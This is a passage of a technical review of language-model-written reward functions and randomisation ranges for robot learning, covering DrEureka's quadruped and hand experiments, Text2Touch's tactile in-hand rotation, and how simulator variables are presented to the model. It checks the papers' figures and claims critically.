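| Physics value | Settings tried | Tolerated by the first policy | Chosen by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5.0 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |

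The simulator measures length in metres, so the test started with centres of mass up to 10 metres outside the robot. Because the test changes one value at a time, it can miss bad combinations. A policy might keep the robot upright on a slippery floor or under a heavy load, but not when the two are combined.

Ma and colleagues attribute GPT-4's choices to its knowledge of physics, and its comments include sensible reasons for them. But 6 of the 13 upper bounds in this configuration are exactly half of the tolerated maximum, including those for friction, bounciness and the strength of random pushes. The baselines don't include a rule that simply halves every range, which would have been easy to test.

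### What the safety instructions changed

The task description for running asks for a speed of exactly 2 metres per second. It then adds the safety instructions: keep the torso near a height of 0.34 metres and the body level, move the legs smoothly, stay within the joint limits, and change the motor commands as little as possible. The reward that won the search looks like this in simplified form:

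```python
speed   = exp(-abs(forward_velocity - 2.0))
height  = exp(-5.0 * abs(torso_height - 0.34))
level   = exp(-5.0 * tilt)                      # tilt is 0 when level
joints  = 0.0 if any_joint_past_limit else 1.0
smooth  = exp(-0.1 * norm(action - last_action))
reward  = speed * height * level * joints * smooth
```

Each of the five terms corresponds to a phrase in the task description, so people had already decided what the reward should measure. How to combine the measurements was left to GPT-4, which multiplied them. High speed can make up for poor posture when terms are added, but here a robot that runs at the right speed with its torso 20 centimetres too low gets only 37 per cent of the full reward, and a single joint past its limit reduces the reward to zero.

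Ma and colleagues decided against adding safety penalties to a finished Eureka reward because an engineer would have to write them, and a penalty that is too large relative to the other terms can make the robot too cautious to do the task.

They also ran the search without the safety instructions, which is plain Eureka. The winning reward was:

```python
speed  = exp(-(forward_velocity - 2.0)**2 / 2)
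smooth = -0.25 * norm(action - last_action)
steady = -0.25 * norm(angular_velocity)
reward = speed + smooth + steady
```

This reward penalizes jerky commands and body rotation but has no term for height or tilt. In simulation, the robot learned to move with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

| Reward, without domain randomisation | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
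|---|---|---|
| With safety instructions | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without (plain Eureka) | 1.83 | 0.0 |

Neither policy had domain randomisation, so the difference on the real robot comes from the reward. Choosing between the two by simulated speed would have selected the one that could not walk on the real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots and other physical systems, notes that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to the real world.

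The comparison uses one winning reward per prompt, so it can't show how often plain Eureka would fail on hardware. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 can identify what a safe gait requires without being told, because the instructions specified the height, posture and joint limits.

### Running on a 5-metre track

Ma and colleagues measured how fast and how far the real robot ran along a 5-metre track in their laboratory. They trained three policies for each configuration, using the teacher-student method. The baseline used a reward and randomisation ranges that other researchers had designed for the same robot. The table gives means, with standard deviations for speed.

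| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DrEureka's best configuration was 39 per cent faster than the human-designed one, and its average was 26 per cent faster. The average is the better guide to what a new user should expect, because the researchers found the best configuration only by trying all 16 on the robot. They couldn't compare the policies' simulated scores, since each policy trains under its own physics ranges. They then tested the best policy on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet. It matched or beat the human-designed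 policy each time, so its lead on the track was probably not just luck.

The fourth row of the table combines DrEureka's reward with the human-designed ranges. Replacing only the human-written reward raised the speed from 1.32 to 1.35 m/s. Replacing the ranges as well raised it to 1.66, so nearly all of the gain in speed over the human design came from the randomisation ranges. The generated reward may have made the robot more reliable, since the distance rose from 4.17 to 4.83 metres and the speeds varied less.

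In simulation, with the same ranges, the generated reward did have a clear advantage, as policies learned faster with it and performed better in the end. The human-written reward, a sum of 12 terms, worked about as well only with a curriculum that raised the target speed step by step. With a fixed target of 2 m/s, policies trained on it made little progress.

The human-designed policy also had a harder task, because it had to learn to follow a range of commanded speeds, while DrEureka's policies trained only for the 2 m/s used in the test. Ma and colleagues say that the exact ranking matters less to them than whether DrEureka can produce a working design at all. The results give good support to the more modest claim that it can.

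### Withholding the tested limits

To find out whether the physics test was necessary, Ma and colleagues left its results out of the third prompt. One version gave GPT-4 only the names of the physics values. The other gave it the full ranges of settings tried, such as −10 to 10 for the shift in the centre of mass. In each version, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors. The researchers counted the speed of these 15 as zero, which gave averages of 0.09 and 0.08 m/s, so the remaining policy must have run at roughly 1.4 m/s in the first version and 1.3 m/s in the second.

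Friction can't explain the second version's failure, because its prompt gave the same friction limits, 0 to 10, as the complete prompt. The failure must have come from parameters whose ranges the test narrows sharply, such as the centre of mass.

Ma and colleagues also take these failures as evidence that GPT-4 had not memorised the human-designed ranges, which were available in public code. If it had, they argue, it could have produced good ranges without any limits. But they had added four joint properties, including joint friction, that the public code did not randomise, so GPT-4 could have remembered every published range and still failed on those four. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-4 had seen similar reward functions.

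The robot averaged 1.66 m/s with GPT-4's domain randomisation ranges. With the full tolerated ranges, it averaged only 1.43 m/s and its motors worked harder. Ranges picked at random within those limits gave 0.98 m/s.

Two older methods tune the ranges by repeatedly training policies, testing them on the real robot and adjusting. With the same limits and 16 configurations in total, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 m/s and Bayesian optimisation reached 1.28 m/s. They took about 10 and 20 hours respectively, while DrEureka took three because it trains all its policies in parallel. Ma and colleagues consider DrEureka safer because it runs no intermediate policies on the robot. However, it leaves 16 sets of policies to try at the end, with no way to screen them first.

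### Turning a cube in the hand

In the second task, the LEAP Hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible in its palm. The policy received only the hand's 16 joint angles and their history, so it had to infer the cube's motion from how the fingers moved. The reward program, however, could read the cube's position and speed from the simulator.

| Design | Rotation (rad) | Time before dropping the cube (s) |
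|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.3 |

The best DrEureka policy rotated the cube 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, and the human-designed policy rotated it 3.24 radians, about half a turn. Ma and colleagues describe this as nearly 300 per cent more rotation, but it is 2.9 times as much, or 190 per cent more. As with the quadruped, they identified the best policy by trying all the candidates on the real hand. The average DrEureka policy turned the cube 1.4 times as far as the human-designed one but tended to drop it before the time was up, which the human-designed policy never did. Because the results varied widely, even the lead in average rotation is uncertain.

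The two rewards also treat speed differently. The human-written one pays for rotation up to 0.25 radians per second and nothing for going faster. A hand that turns the cube steadily at that speed covers 5 radians in 20 seconds. GPT-4 wrote this term instead:

```python
if spin > 0.25:
    spin_reward = 0.25 + (1 - exp(0.25 - spin))
else:
    spin_reward = spin
```

It gives 0.25 at 0.25 rad/s, 0.47 at 0.5 rad/s and 0.78 at 1 rad/s. This reward program therefore rewards turning faster than 0.25 rad/s, although Ma and colleagues say that the policy gets no explicit reward for doing so. Their statement is true of the task score they used in the search. The comparison on the real hand measured total rotation, so it favoured a reward that keeps rising with speed. This can't fully explain the result, since the human-designed policy averaged only 0.16 rad/s and never got close to its cap.

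People also supplied more physical knowledge for this task. They weighed the real cube and put its mass, 0.046 kilograms, in the prompt, and GPT-4 varied the mass between 0.04 and 0.05 kilograms. They had also chosen narrower settings for the physics test to try. For the cube's mass and centre of mass, the test produced the same limits as the settings they had chosen, so it contributed nothing there.

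### Walking on a yoga ball

Researchers had already worked out designs for running and cube rotation that transfer to the real robot. Ma and colleagues then tried a task with no such design, in which the Go1 balances and walks on an inflated yoga ball 34 inches (86 centimetres) across. They adapted a simulator in which the same robot plays with a small football. The simulator treats the ball as rigid, but a real yoga ball bends and bounces, so they told GPT-4 about the difference and asked it to account for this in the randomisation ranges.

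The reward that came out of the search is, in simplified form:

```python
height = 0.0
if torso_height >= 2 * ball_radius:
    height = 1.5 * exp((torso_height - 2 * ball_radius) / 7.0)
balance = 2.0 * mean(exp(-foot_distance_to_ball_top / 5.0))
smooth  = -1.0 * mean(abs(action - last_action))
gentle  = -0.3 * mean(abs(action))
reward  = height + balance + smooth + gentle
```

The first two terms give little guidance on posture, because the temperatures of 7 and 5 make them almost flat. Once the torso is above the ball, raising it by 10 centimetres increases the height term by about 1.4 per cent. Moving all four feet from 20 to 50 centimetres away from the top of the ball lowers the balance term only from 1.92 to 1.81. The robot therefore earns about 3.4 points per step, before penalties, for being on the ball in almost any position. GPT-4 made the same mistake with the posture term for the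 running humanoid. The mistake does little harm here, because the task score is also just the number of steps the robot stays up.

The penalties again follow the prompt, which asked GPT-4 to discourage jittery or fast actions that might burn out the motors. These penalties may matter more than the posture terms. In an early round of the search, GPT-4 multiplied the smoothness penalty by five and roughly doubled the height reward, and the task score averaged over training rose from 116 to 408. Each score comes from one training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

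In laboratory trials, the real robot averaged 15.4 seconds on the ball. A person held a loose strap attached to the robot, keeping the strap horizontal so that it gave no upward support, and the ball could move only within a metre of the centre. The average in simulation was only 10.7 seconds, probably because the simulator kept changing the physics and pushing the robot. In outdoor demonstrations, with its speed limited, the robot kept going for more than four minutes. It crossed grass, pavements and wooden bridges, and stayed up when someone kicked the ball or let air out of it.

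DrEureka did not test a human-written reward on the ball, so it is hard to say how much easier GPT-4 made the task. But the test shows that the method can produce a working policy for a new task on real hardware, even when the simulator gets an important part of the physics wrong.

### Later tests on walking robots

Stamatopoulou, Li and Kanoulas (2024), in *SDS*, replaced the written task description with a single video of the movement. GPT-4o wrote reward programs from the video and revised them using footage and measurements from training. They report that a Go1 trained this way trotted, bounded, paced and hopped without failures in simulation and on the real robot.

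A humanoid is harder to keep upright than a quadruped. In *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025), several GPT-4.1 agents plan training in stages and write the reward, randomisation ranges and training settings for each stage. Another agent adjusts the next stage based on the results, and a database stores earlier designs for reuse. When the system started without a human-written reward, its first policies did worse in simulation than the human baseline. After five rounds, it scored about four times the baseline on survival and about three times on following the commanded speed. A real 0.6-metre-tall humanoid then walked outdoors and over a 5-centimetre step. Zhu and colleagues describe these hardware tests as qualitative, so the gains over the human baseline were measured only in simulation.

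*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains one controller in advance on human movements and interactions with objects, instead of training a policy for each reward. The controller takes a description of the desired behaviour as an extra input. The system computes this input by applying a reward program to a fixed collection of stored states and averaging their learned codes, giving more weight to states with high reward. A language model revises the program's stages and terms, while a numerical optimiser tunes its constants. Testing a candidate takes a batch of simulated attempts, 192 for tuning, instead of a training run.

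A Unitree G1 humanoid has used its onboard perception to carry out skills found this way. The fixed controller limits what a reward can achieve, since the robot can only reuse and combine movements it already learned. The reward program also keeps running after training. InterEvolve recomputes the controller's input at every step from the current situation, so on a real robot the program must use estimated object positions.

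Human-written rewards have also improved. Humanoid controllers have often used 20 or more reward terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that a much smaller set, including rewards for following the commanded speed and for not falling, also transfers to real humanoids, especially when the simulator gives the robot random pushes. Short rewards are quicker to tune by hand, which weakens one reason to automate the work. According to *MAPL* (2026), which proposes a competing method for legged robots, generated rewards still need a lot of tuning on complex tasks, which would further weaken the case for automation.

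Newer language models have not removed the need for hardware tests either. Atasever and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write reward code for a simulated four-legged robot. When the prompt did not specify a gait, the policy followed every commanded speed from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s, while the human-written reward failed at the two highest speeds. But the robot bounded at every speed and bounced visibly at 0.3 m/s. When the prompt prescribed a gait for each speed, the policy failed in every attempt at 1.9 m/s and above. Average speed alone did not reveal the poor movement, as with plain Eureka's dragging gait, and it is unknown whether any of these policies would work on a real robot.

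Some researchers test the reward on real data without running a new policy. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) used recordings of people remotely controlling a real robot through three manipulation tasks, and checked whether generated rewards scored the successful recordings above the failed ones. The rewards ranked about 96.5 per cent of the pairs correctly. This method avoids the risk of damaging the robot, but it tests the reward only on behaviour that people chose to record. It would probably miss the problem with a reward like plain Eureka's unless a recording showed a robot moving quickly with its hip on the ground.

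## Text2Touch: generated rewards for a robot hand with touch sensors

In DrEureka's hand experiment, the cube lay in the robot's palm. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used generated rewards for a task in which only the fingertips hold the object, so the hand can drop it at any moment. The finished policy cannot see the object and has to rely on touch.

### Turning an object in mid-air

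The robot is an Allegro Hand with a TacTip sensor on each fingertip. Each sensor has a soft skin and, behind it, a small camera that films how the skin deforms on contact. The hand has up to 30 seconds to turn an object as far as it can about a given axis without resting it on the palm. Field and colleagues tested three perpendicular axes, with the palm facing up and facing down.

The fingers soon reach the end of their range, so some must let go and take a new hold while the others keep the object up. This makes the reward hard to write. Rewarding contact teaches the hand to hold on but also discourages it from lifting its fingers, and rewarding speed can lead it to lose its grip.

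As in Eureka's cube-turning task, the simulator sets a new target orientation each time the object reaches the current one. In Text2Touch, each new target is always a small turn beyond the last. The task score F is the number of targets reached. An attempt ends early if the object strays too far from its target or axis, or if no fingertip touches it.

The human-written reward comes from *AnyRotate* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system that five of the six Text2Touch researchers had worked on. The reward adds up 15 weighted terms for quantities such as the object's spin, the angle of each contact and the torque in the joints. It then adds fixed amounts for good contacts and success, and subtracts fixed amounts for bad contacts and failure. A separate factor scales many of the penalties.

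### From the reward search to the real hand

The search is a small version of Eureka, with five rounds of four reward programs each. A policy trains with each program for 150 million simulated steps, less than 2 per cent of the 8 billion used for a final policy. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, a search took about 24 hours and a final training run took about 12.

The final run produces a teacher policy that takes privileged state as input, including the object's position, spin, mass and size. The student policy gets only the joint and touch readings from the last 30 steps (1.5 seconds), and it runs on the real hand without further tuning. The reward program uses exact contacts and positions from the simulator, not readings from real touch sensors.

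Field and colleagues kept the student's training and the hardware set-up as they were in AnyRotate, so the generated and human-written versions differ only in the reward. They had designed that pipeline around the human-written reward, which should favour the human-written version if anything. The generated rewards had the advantage of a search, as in the original Eureka tests.

### Changing Eureka's prompt

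Eureka's original prompt shows the language model a generic function outline and leaves it to find the variables in the simulator's code. The simulator in Text2Touch has more than 70 variables, and the models often used unsuitable ones or wrote invalid code. Field and colleagues therefore replaced the outline with one that lists every available variable and its type.

Text2Touch also changed how the reward accounts for success and failure. Eureka added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the language model wrote. Text2Touch's prompt instead gives the model two variables, a success bonus and a penalty for ending the attempt early, which it can scale to suit its other reward terms.

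Text2Touch tested each change separately with five language models. For each combination of model and prompt, it ran five searches, which produced 100 programs, and then ran full training five times with the best one. The table gives the highest number of full rotations per attempt, measured in simulation with privileged state.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
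|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka's original | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| With variable list | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| With adjustable bonus and penalty | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| With both | 5.46 | 5.38 | 5.48 | 5.41 | 5.08 |

No model succeeded without the adjustable bonus and penalty. The variable list was also essential for three models, but Llama and DeepSeek did as well or better without it. Field and colleagues say the list greatly reduced code failures, but they report only one figure per model for the share of programs that ran, so the size of the effect is unclear.

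GPT-4o's best program suggests why the bonus mattered so much. With names shortened, it is:

```python
position = 0.5 * exp(-0.8 * distance(object, target))
turn     = 0.3 * exp(-3.0 * norm(relative_quaternion))
touch    = log(1 + 0.5 * fingertips_touching)
grip     = log(1 + 0.7 * good_contacts)
reward   = position + turn + touch + grip
reward  += 25 * success_bonus - early_end_penalty
```

The `turn` term should reward the hand for bringing the object closer to its target orientation, but it contains a mistake. A quaternion describes a rotation with four numbers whose norm is always 1, so the term is 0.015 whether the object matches the target or is upside down. Only the bonus rewards the hand for turning the object.

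The contact terms reward keeping still. If all four fingertips have good contact, lifting one lowers the reward by about 0.39 per step. The bonus has to outweigh this loss, and GPT-4o multiplied the bonus by 25. The policy could learn from the bonus alone, probably because each target is only a small turn ahead. In this program, the researchers wrote the test that decides when the object has turned far enough, and GPT-4o contributed the contact terms and the size of the bonus.

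A reward with a working orientation term needs a large bonus too. When the object reaches its target, the simulator moves the target away and the orientation term drops, so a policy could get more reward by stopping the object just short of the target, like the parked cube in the first section. The best programs from the five models multiply the bonus by between 5 and 50. None of the four prompts combines the original set-up with a larger fixed bonus, which might have worked as well.

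The penalty looks much less important. Field and colleagues describe both variables as necessary for any success, but the best programs from Llama and DeepSeek omit the penalty, and Gemini's best program multiplies it by 0.001.

Text2Touch also points out that DeepSeek measured the object's error with *keypoints*, points on the object that are compared with matching points on the target, just as the hidden success test does. But the simulator code added to the prompt shows these keypoints going into the function that computes the bonus, which is a strong hint to use them.

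### Results in simulation

The next table gives the share of programs that ran and the average performance of each model's best reward over five full training runs. It also gives results for the three generated rewards that Field and colleagues tested on the real hand. Time is how long an attempt lasted, up to a maximum of 30 seconds.

| Reward | Programs that ran | Rotations, simulated | Time, simulated (s) | Rotations, real | Time, real (s) |
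|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | n/a | 4.73 | 26.8 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 5.20 | 23.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76% | 5.29 | 23.8 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 5.12 | 22.4 | 1.37 | 25.1 |
| o3-mini | 92% | 5.26 | 23.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45% | 5.28 | 23.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

In simulation, the teachers trained with generated rewards turned the object 8 to 12 per cent further than the one trained with the human-written reward, but lost it about three to four seconds sooner. The students showed the same trade-off with heavier objects and unfamiliar shapes. Students trained from the generated rewards turned the heavier objects 3.02 to 3.38 times, compared with 2.94 for the student trained from the human-written reward. The difference was smaller with unfamiliar shapes, which they turned 2.47 to 2.68 times, compared with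 2.44. The student trained from the human-written reward held the object longest in both tests.

The choice of language model had little effect on the best result. Three further models, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, also reached between 5.3 and 5.5 rotations. The models differed much more in how often they found a reward that worked. With both changes to the prompt, the solve rate, meaning how often the task score exceeded 1, was 84 per cent for GPT-4o, between 16 and 31 per cent for DeepSeek, o3-mini and Gemini, and 10 per cent for Llama. (GPT-4o's solve rate is higher than its share of programs that ran, so the two figures must use different totals.)

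DeepSeek and o3-mini, the two reasoning models among the five, wrote the most programs that ran, but most of their attempts failed to solve the task.

### Results on the real hand

Field and colleagues used simulation results to choose the three generated rewards for the hardware test: Gemini's for the most rotations, GPT-4o's for the highest solve rate and DeepSeek's for the student policy that held the object longest. This makes the result more convincing than DrEureka's best-of-16 figures, because they didn't choose the rewards based on performance on the real hand.

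The test used ten household objects weighing between 10 and 89 grams, including a plastic lemon, a tin cylinder and a rubber duck. Testing each object with three axes and two palm directions gave 60 combinations per policy. Field and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated each combination or how much the results varied.

All three generated rewards beat the human-written one on average, and DeepSeek's led to 38 per cent more rotation and 25 per cent longer attempts. The lead was uneven, however. These are the average rotations for each axis and palm direction:

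| Reward | Up, z | Down, z | Up, y | Down, y | Up, x | Down, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.42 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.34 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.12 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.45 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.78 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

The generated rewards did better than the human-written reward in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Nearly all of DeepSeek's lead comes from two settings, the z axis with the palm up and the y axis with the palm down. Over the other four, it averaged only 0.02 rotations more than the human-written reward. Without repeated trials, it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek's policy is better in those two settings or the difference is due to chance.

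In simulation, the policy trained on the human-written reward had the steadiest grip, but on the real hand the policies trained on the three generated rewards all held the objects for longer. Field and colleagues suggest that the generated-reward policies had learned fast movements and so reacted strongly to small changes in contact. The simulator treats fingertips as rigid, which makes contact signals abrupt, and these policies sometimes failed there. Real TacTip skin gives a smoother signal, which may have let them detect slips early and regrip. The explanation is plausible, but Field and colleagues based it on the result tables and on watching the robot, and did not test it.

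Unlike the human-written reward, the five best generated programs do not penalise motor torque or effort. In DrEureka, leaving safety out of the prompt led to a quadruped policy that fell over at the start. Text2Touch's policies still transferred to the real hand, perhaps because a hand fixed in place can do little worse than drop the object it is holding.

The experiment covers one task on one hand with one kind of sensor. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) reports that evidence that touch-based skills carry over to different sensors is still limited.

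### How much shorter the generated code is

The human-written reward uses 66 variables and 111 lines of code. The best generated programs use 5 to 12 variables and 24 to 43 lines. The Halstead volume, a measure of program size based on the number and variety of symbols, is 2,576 for the human-written reward, 994 for DeepSeek's and 211 to 370 for the other four.

These figures exaggerate the difference. The human-written function also determines when an attempt has succeeded or failed, counts successes and rotations, and records about two dozen values for the training log. The generated programs receive the bonus and penalty already calculated, so the code for that doesn't count towards their length.

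More than half of the human-written reward's inputs are weights, thresholds and other settings, which are hard-coded as numbers in the generated programs. Only about two dozen inputs describe the hand and the object. Counting only those, the generated rewards use roughly a fifth to a half as many variables as the human-written one, rather than the tenth that Field and colleagues report.

The generated programs also build on human work. All five use `n_good_contacts`, the number of fingertips that touch the object at a suitable angle. The researchers had already written the code for this count, which the human-written reward uses too. They had also designed the moving targets, the success test, the training curriculum and the student. They tried several task descriptions before choosing one that mentions letting go of the object and taking a new hold. Simpler descriptions had been too vague,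 and more detailed ones steered the models towards human preferences.

### Other uses of language models with robot hands

*DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also reported results on a real hand with touch sensors, but used language models for purposes other than writing the reward. It trained policies in simulation for an Allegro Hand mounted on a robot arm. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, compared simulated pictures with real photographs and rated the realism of the simulation from 1 to 10. A numerical optimiser used the ratings to adjust the domain randomisation. A language model also split each task into smaller skills and wrote success criteria for them.

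The policies succeeded in 78.2 per cent of real attempts, averaged over six tasks that included stacking blocks, pouring and turning a cube in the hand. The ratings helped, since replacing them with random numbers lowered the average to 67.1 per cent. How they helped with the physics is less clear. Zeng and colleagues report that the optimised friction values moved much closer to measured ones, but a still picture shows very little about friction.

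DexSim2Real doesn't say who wrote the reward. The success criteria may have formed part of it, but the paper mentions only a "composite reward" for training the combined skills, so it is not evidence that generated rewards work on real hands. The comparison with DrEureka, which averaged 65.1 per cent on the same tasks, doesn't show whether they do, because the paper describes DrEureka only as a way of generating domain randomisation. People designed the policy network and the rule that makes practice harder as the robot improves. Replacing the language model's list of skills with a manual curriculum lowered the average by only 4.1 percentage points.

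*GenDexHand* (2025) gives the language model more of the work that people did in Text2Touch. For simulated tasks with a Shadow Hand on a robot arm, the model writes the reward function, the success test and extra inputs for the policy. People supply a detailed description of the simulator and examples of how to structure the code. Having the model write the success test saves labour but removes a safeguard. In Text2Touch, GPT-4o's faulty orientation term did little harm because the bonus came from a test that the researchers had written. If the same model writes both functions, one misunderstanding of the task can affect both the reward and the score meant to check it.

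## What the language model must know about the simulator

A reward program turns the simulator's numbers into a score, so the language model has to know which numbers exist and what they mean. Text2Reward's users write a description of the simulator's classes, and Text2Touch's prompt lists more than 70 variables with their types. Eureka takes this information directly from the simulator's source code.

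### What Eureka's prompt contains

An Isaac Gym task is a Python class. One of its functions, `compute_observations`, collects the numbers that the policy receives as input. Ma and colleagues wrote a script that copies this function and the code it calls into the prompt. The script leaves out the rest of the class, including the human-written reward. For the running humanoid, GPT-4 sees code like this (much shortened):

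```python
class Humanoid(VecTask):
    def compute_observations(self):
        ... = compute_humanoid_observations(
            self.root_states, self.targets, self.dof_pos, ...)

def compute_humanoid_observations(root_states, targets, dof_pos, ...):
    torso_position = root_states[:, 0:3]
    ...
    velocity = root_states[:, 7:10]
    to_target = targets - torso_position
    potentials = -norm(to_target) / dt
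```

The prompt's most important rule is that the reward function may take only variables that belong to the class, which have the prefix `self.`. The variable `velocity` isn't one of them because it exists only inside the second function. To reward speed, GPT-4 can write a reward function that takes `root_states` as input and uses columns 7 to 9, which the code shows contain the velocity.

Copying only this part of the code makes the prompt shorter, so it costs less to process and the model can read all of it. It also keeps the simulator's inner workings out of the prompt, so the same instructions should work with other simulators.

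The observation code also contains hints. Engineers wrote it for the policy, so they had already picked out the quantities that a controller might need. For the humanoid, the code GPT-4 sees includes the main component of a good reward, even though the prompt omits the human-written one. The variable `potentials` is the negative distance to a target divided by the length of a time step, and the class also stores its previous value. Subtracting the previous value from the current one gives the speed towards the target, which is essentially the task score.

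### Reading an array of 376 numbers

In the test with the MuJoCo simulator, GPT-4 had much less readable code to work with. The humanoid's state came as one array of 376 numbers, and a long comment explained the order:

| Index | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Height of the torso |
| 1–4 | Orientation of the torso |
| 5–21 | Joint angles |
| 22–27 | Velocity and rotation speed of the torso |
| 28–44 | Joint speeds |
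| 45–375 | Masses, velocities and forces for the parts of the body |

GPT-4 had to work out, for example, that `obs[:, 22]` is the forward speed. Even so, Eureka's reward led to a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward.

So GPT-4 can manage without named variables if a comment explains each number. But the task score depends only on entry 22, so the task requires less of the table than its length suggests. The comment also misnumbers one hip joint as 19 instead of 10, which doesn't harm a reward for speed but could ruin one for a particular leg movement.

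### Choosing which variables to show

A reward program can use only the information exposed to it. For instance, the MuJoCo array leaves out the torso's horizontal position, so a program that reads only the current array can reward speed but not standing on a marked spot.

A language model can still derive new quantities from the ones it has. For a simulated swimmer made of jointed links, the model in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) wrote code to compute the angles between neighbouring links, the kinetic energy, the distance moved and the total torque. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024), the model only has to pick the variable that best measures progress at each stage of the task and state whether it should rise or fall. People supply helper functions, such as one that computes the distance between an object and its goal.

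When a simulator exposes many variables, the language model may keep using the same few. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* addresses this with a table that lists how many reward programs have used each variable and how much the variable has contributed to success. The contribution is a rough estimate, since the system divides each program's success rate equally among its variables. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to try variables with a high contribution and few uses. GPT-4 has to choose different variables in odd-numbered rounds. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps the variables and changes the formulas, unless the previous best reward scored below a threshold.

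Given the same budget as Eureka, five batches of 16 programs, this system did better on nine of the 20 two-handed tasks, equally well on five and worse on six. In a test of the separate parts, adding the table raised the success rate on a task called DoorCloseOutward from 0.37 to 0.59, but Eureka reached 0.96. The system reached 1.00 only after the researchers lowered the threshold so that GPT-4 spent more rounds on formulas. Choosing variables was apparently not the main difficulty in this task.

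Extra information doesn't always help. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write rewards for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and goals. The reward function receives the cells the agent can see, its position, the object it is carrying and a short text about the latest event. Removing the event text made no difference on the DoorKey task and improved results on KeyCorridor.

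Misreading the interface was one of the two most common faults in rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt. In the main experiment, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, the first prompt described the interface only briefly. Revising the reward after short training runs raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 31.2 to 86.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues then compared single-attempt and revised rewards on two tasks with three models, including Claude Opus 5. This time, the prompts for both included the same full description of the actions, observations and extra fields, and the same warnings about common faults. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Part of the apparent benefit of revision may therefore have come from information that the first prompt could have included.

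### How much the names matter

A variable called `goal_pos` probably holds the position where an object should end up. If the same variable were called `x7`, the model would have to work out its meaning from the surrounding code, which may not explain it. Renaming the variables in Eureka's prompt and repeating the search would directly test how much the names matter, but Ma and colleagues did not do this. Experiments on other kinds of code have had mixed results on whether descriptive names help.

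In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model writes a program that predicts how a small simulated world behaves. When the researchers replaced meaningful names of environments and objects with less informative labels, their method, Pinductor, earned less reward across the environments tested. A competing method, POMDP Coder, lost less reward and sometimes did better without the names. POMDP Coder also learns from recordings of the world's hidden state, which still show what the objects do. Suggestive names can also mislead a model. Some of this pattern may be chance, because the experiments used ten seeds and the error ranges were wide.

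*Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025) found that disguising the variable names in students' programs made no significant difference when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini assessed them, while an older method based on CodeBERT lost about 20 per cent of its score. Names probably matter more for writing rewards than for judging a finished program, which shows how it uses each variable. Observation code often receives a goal position as an input and passes it on, so the name may be the only clue to its purpose.

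*When Names Disappear* (2025) describes ways to rename identifiers in code that would suit a test of reward writing. One replaces names with terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine. Another uses misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. Misleading names in Eureka's prompt would show whether the model relies on what the code does or on the names.

Even a good variable name doesn't show the format of the data. In Text2Touch, for example, GPT-4o misused a quaternion in an orientation term. Liu and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes in MLREF by having the model list the relevant variables, with their types, array shapes and descriptions, before it writes any reward terms. The list can expose an undefined variable or a wrong shape, but it is less likely to correct a misunderstanding, because the same model writes the descriptions.

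### When exact positions are not available

A reward program can't directly read exact object positions when the task begins with objects in a real room, or when the only data are old recordings.

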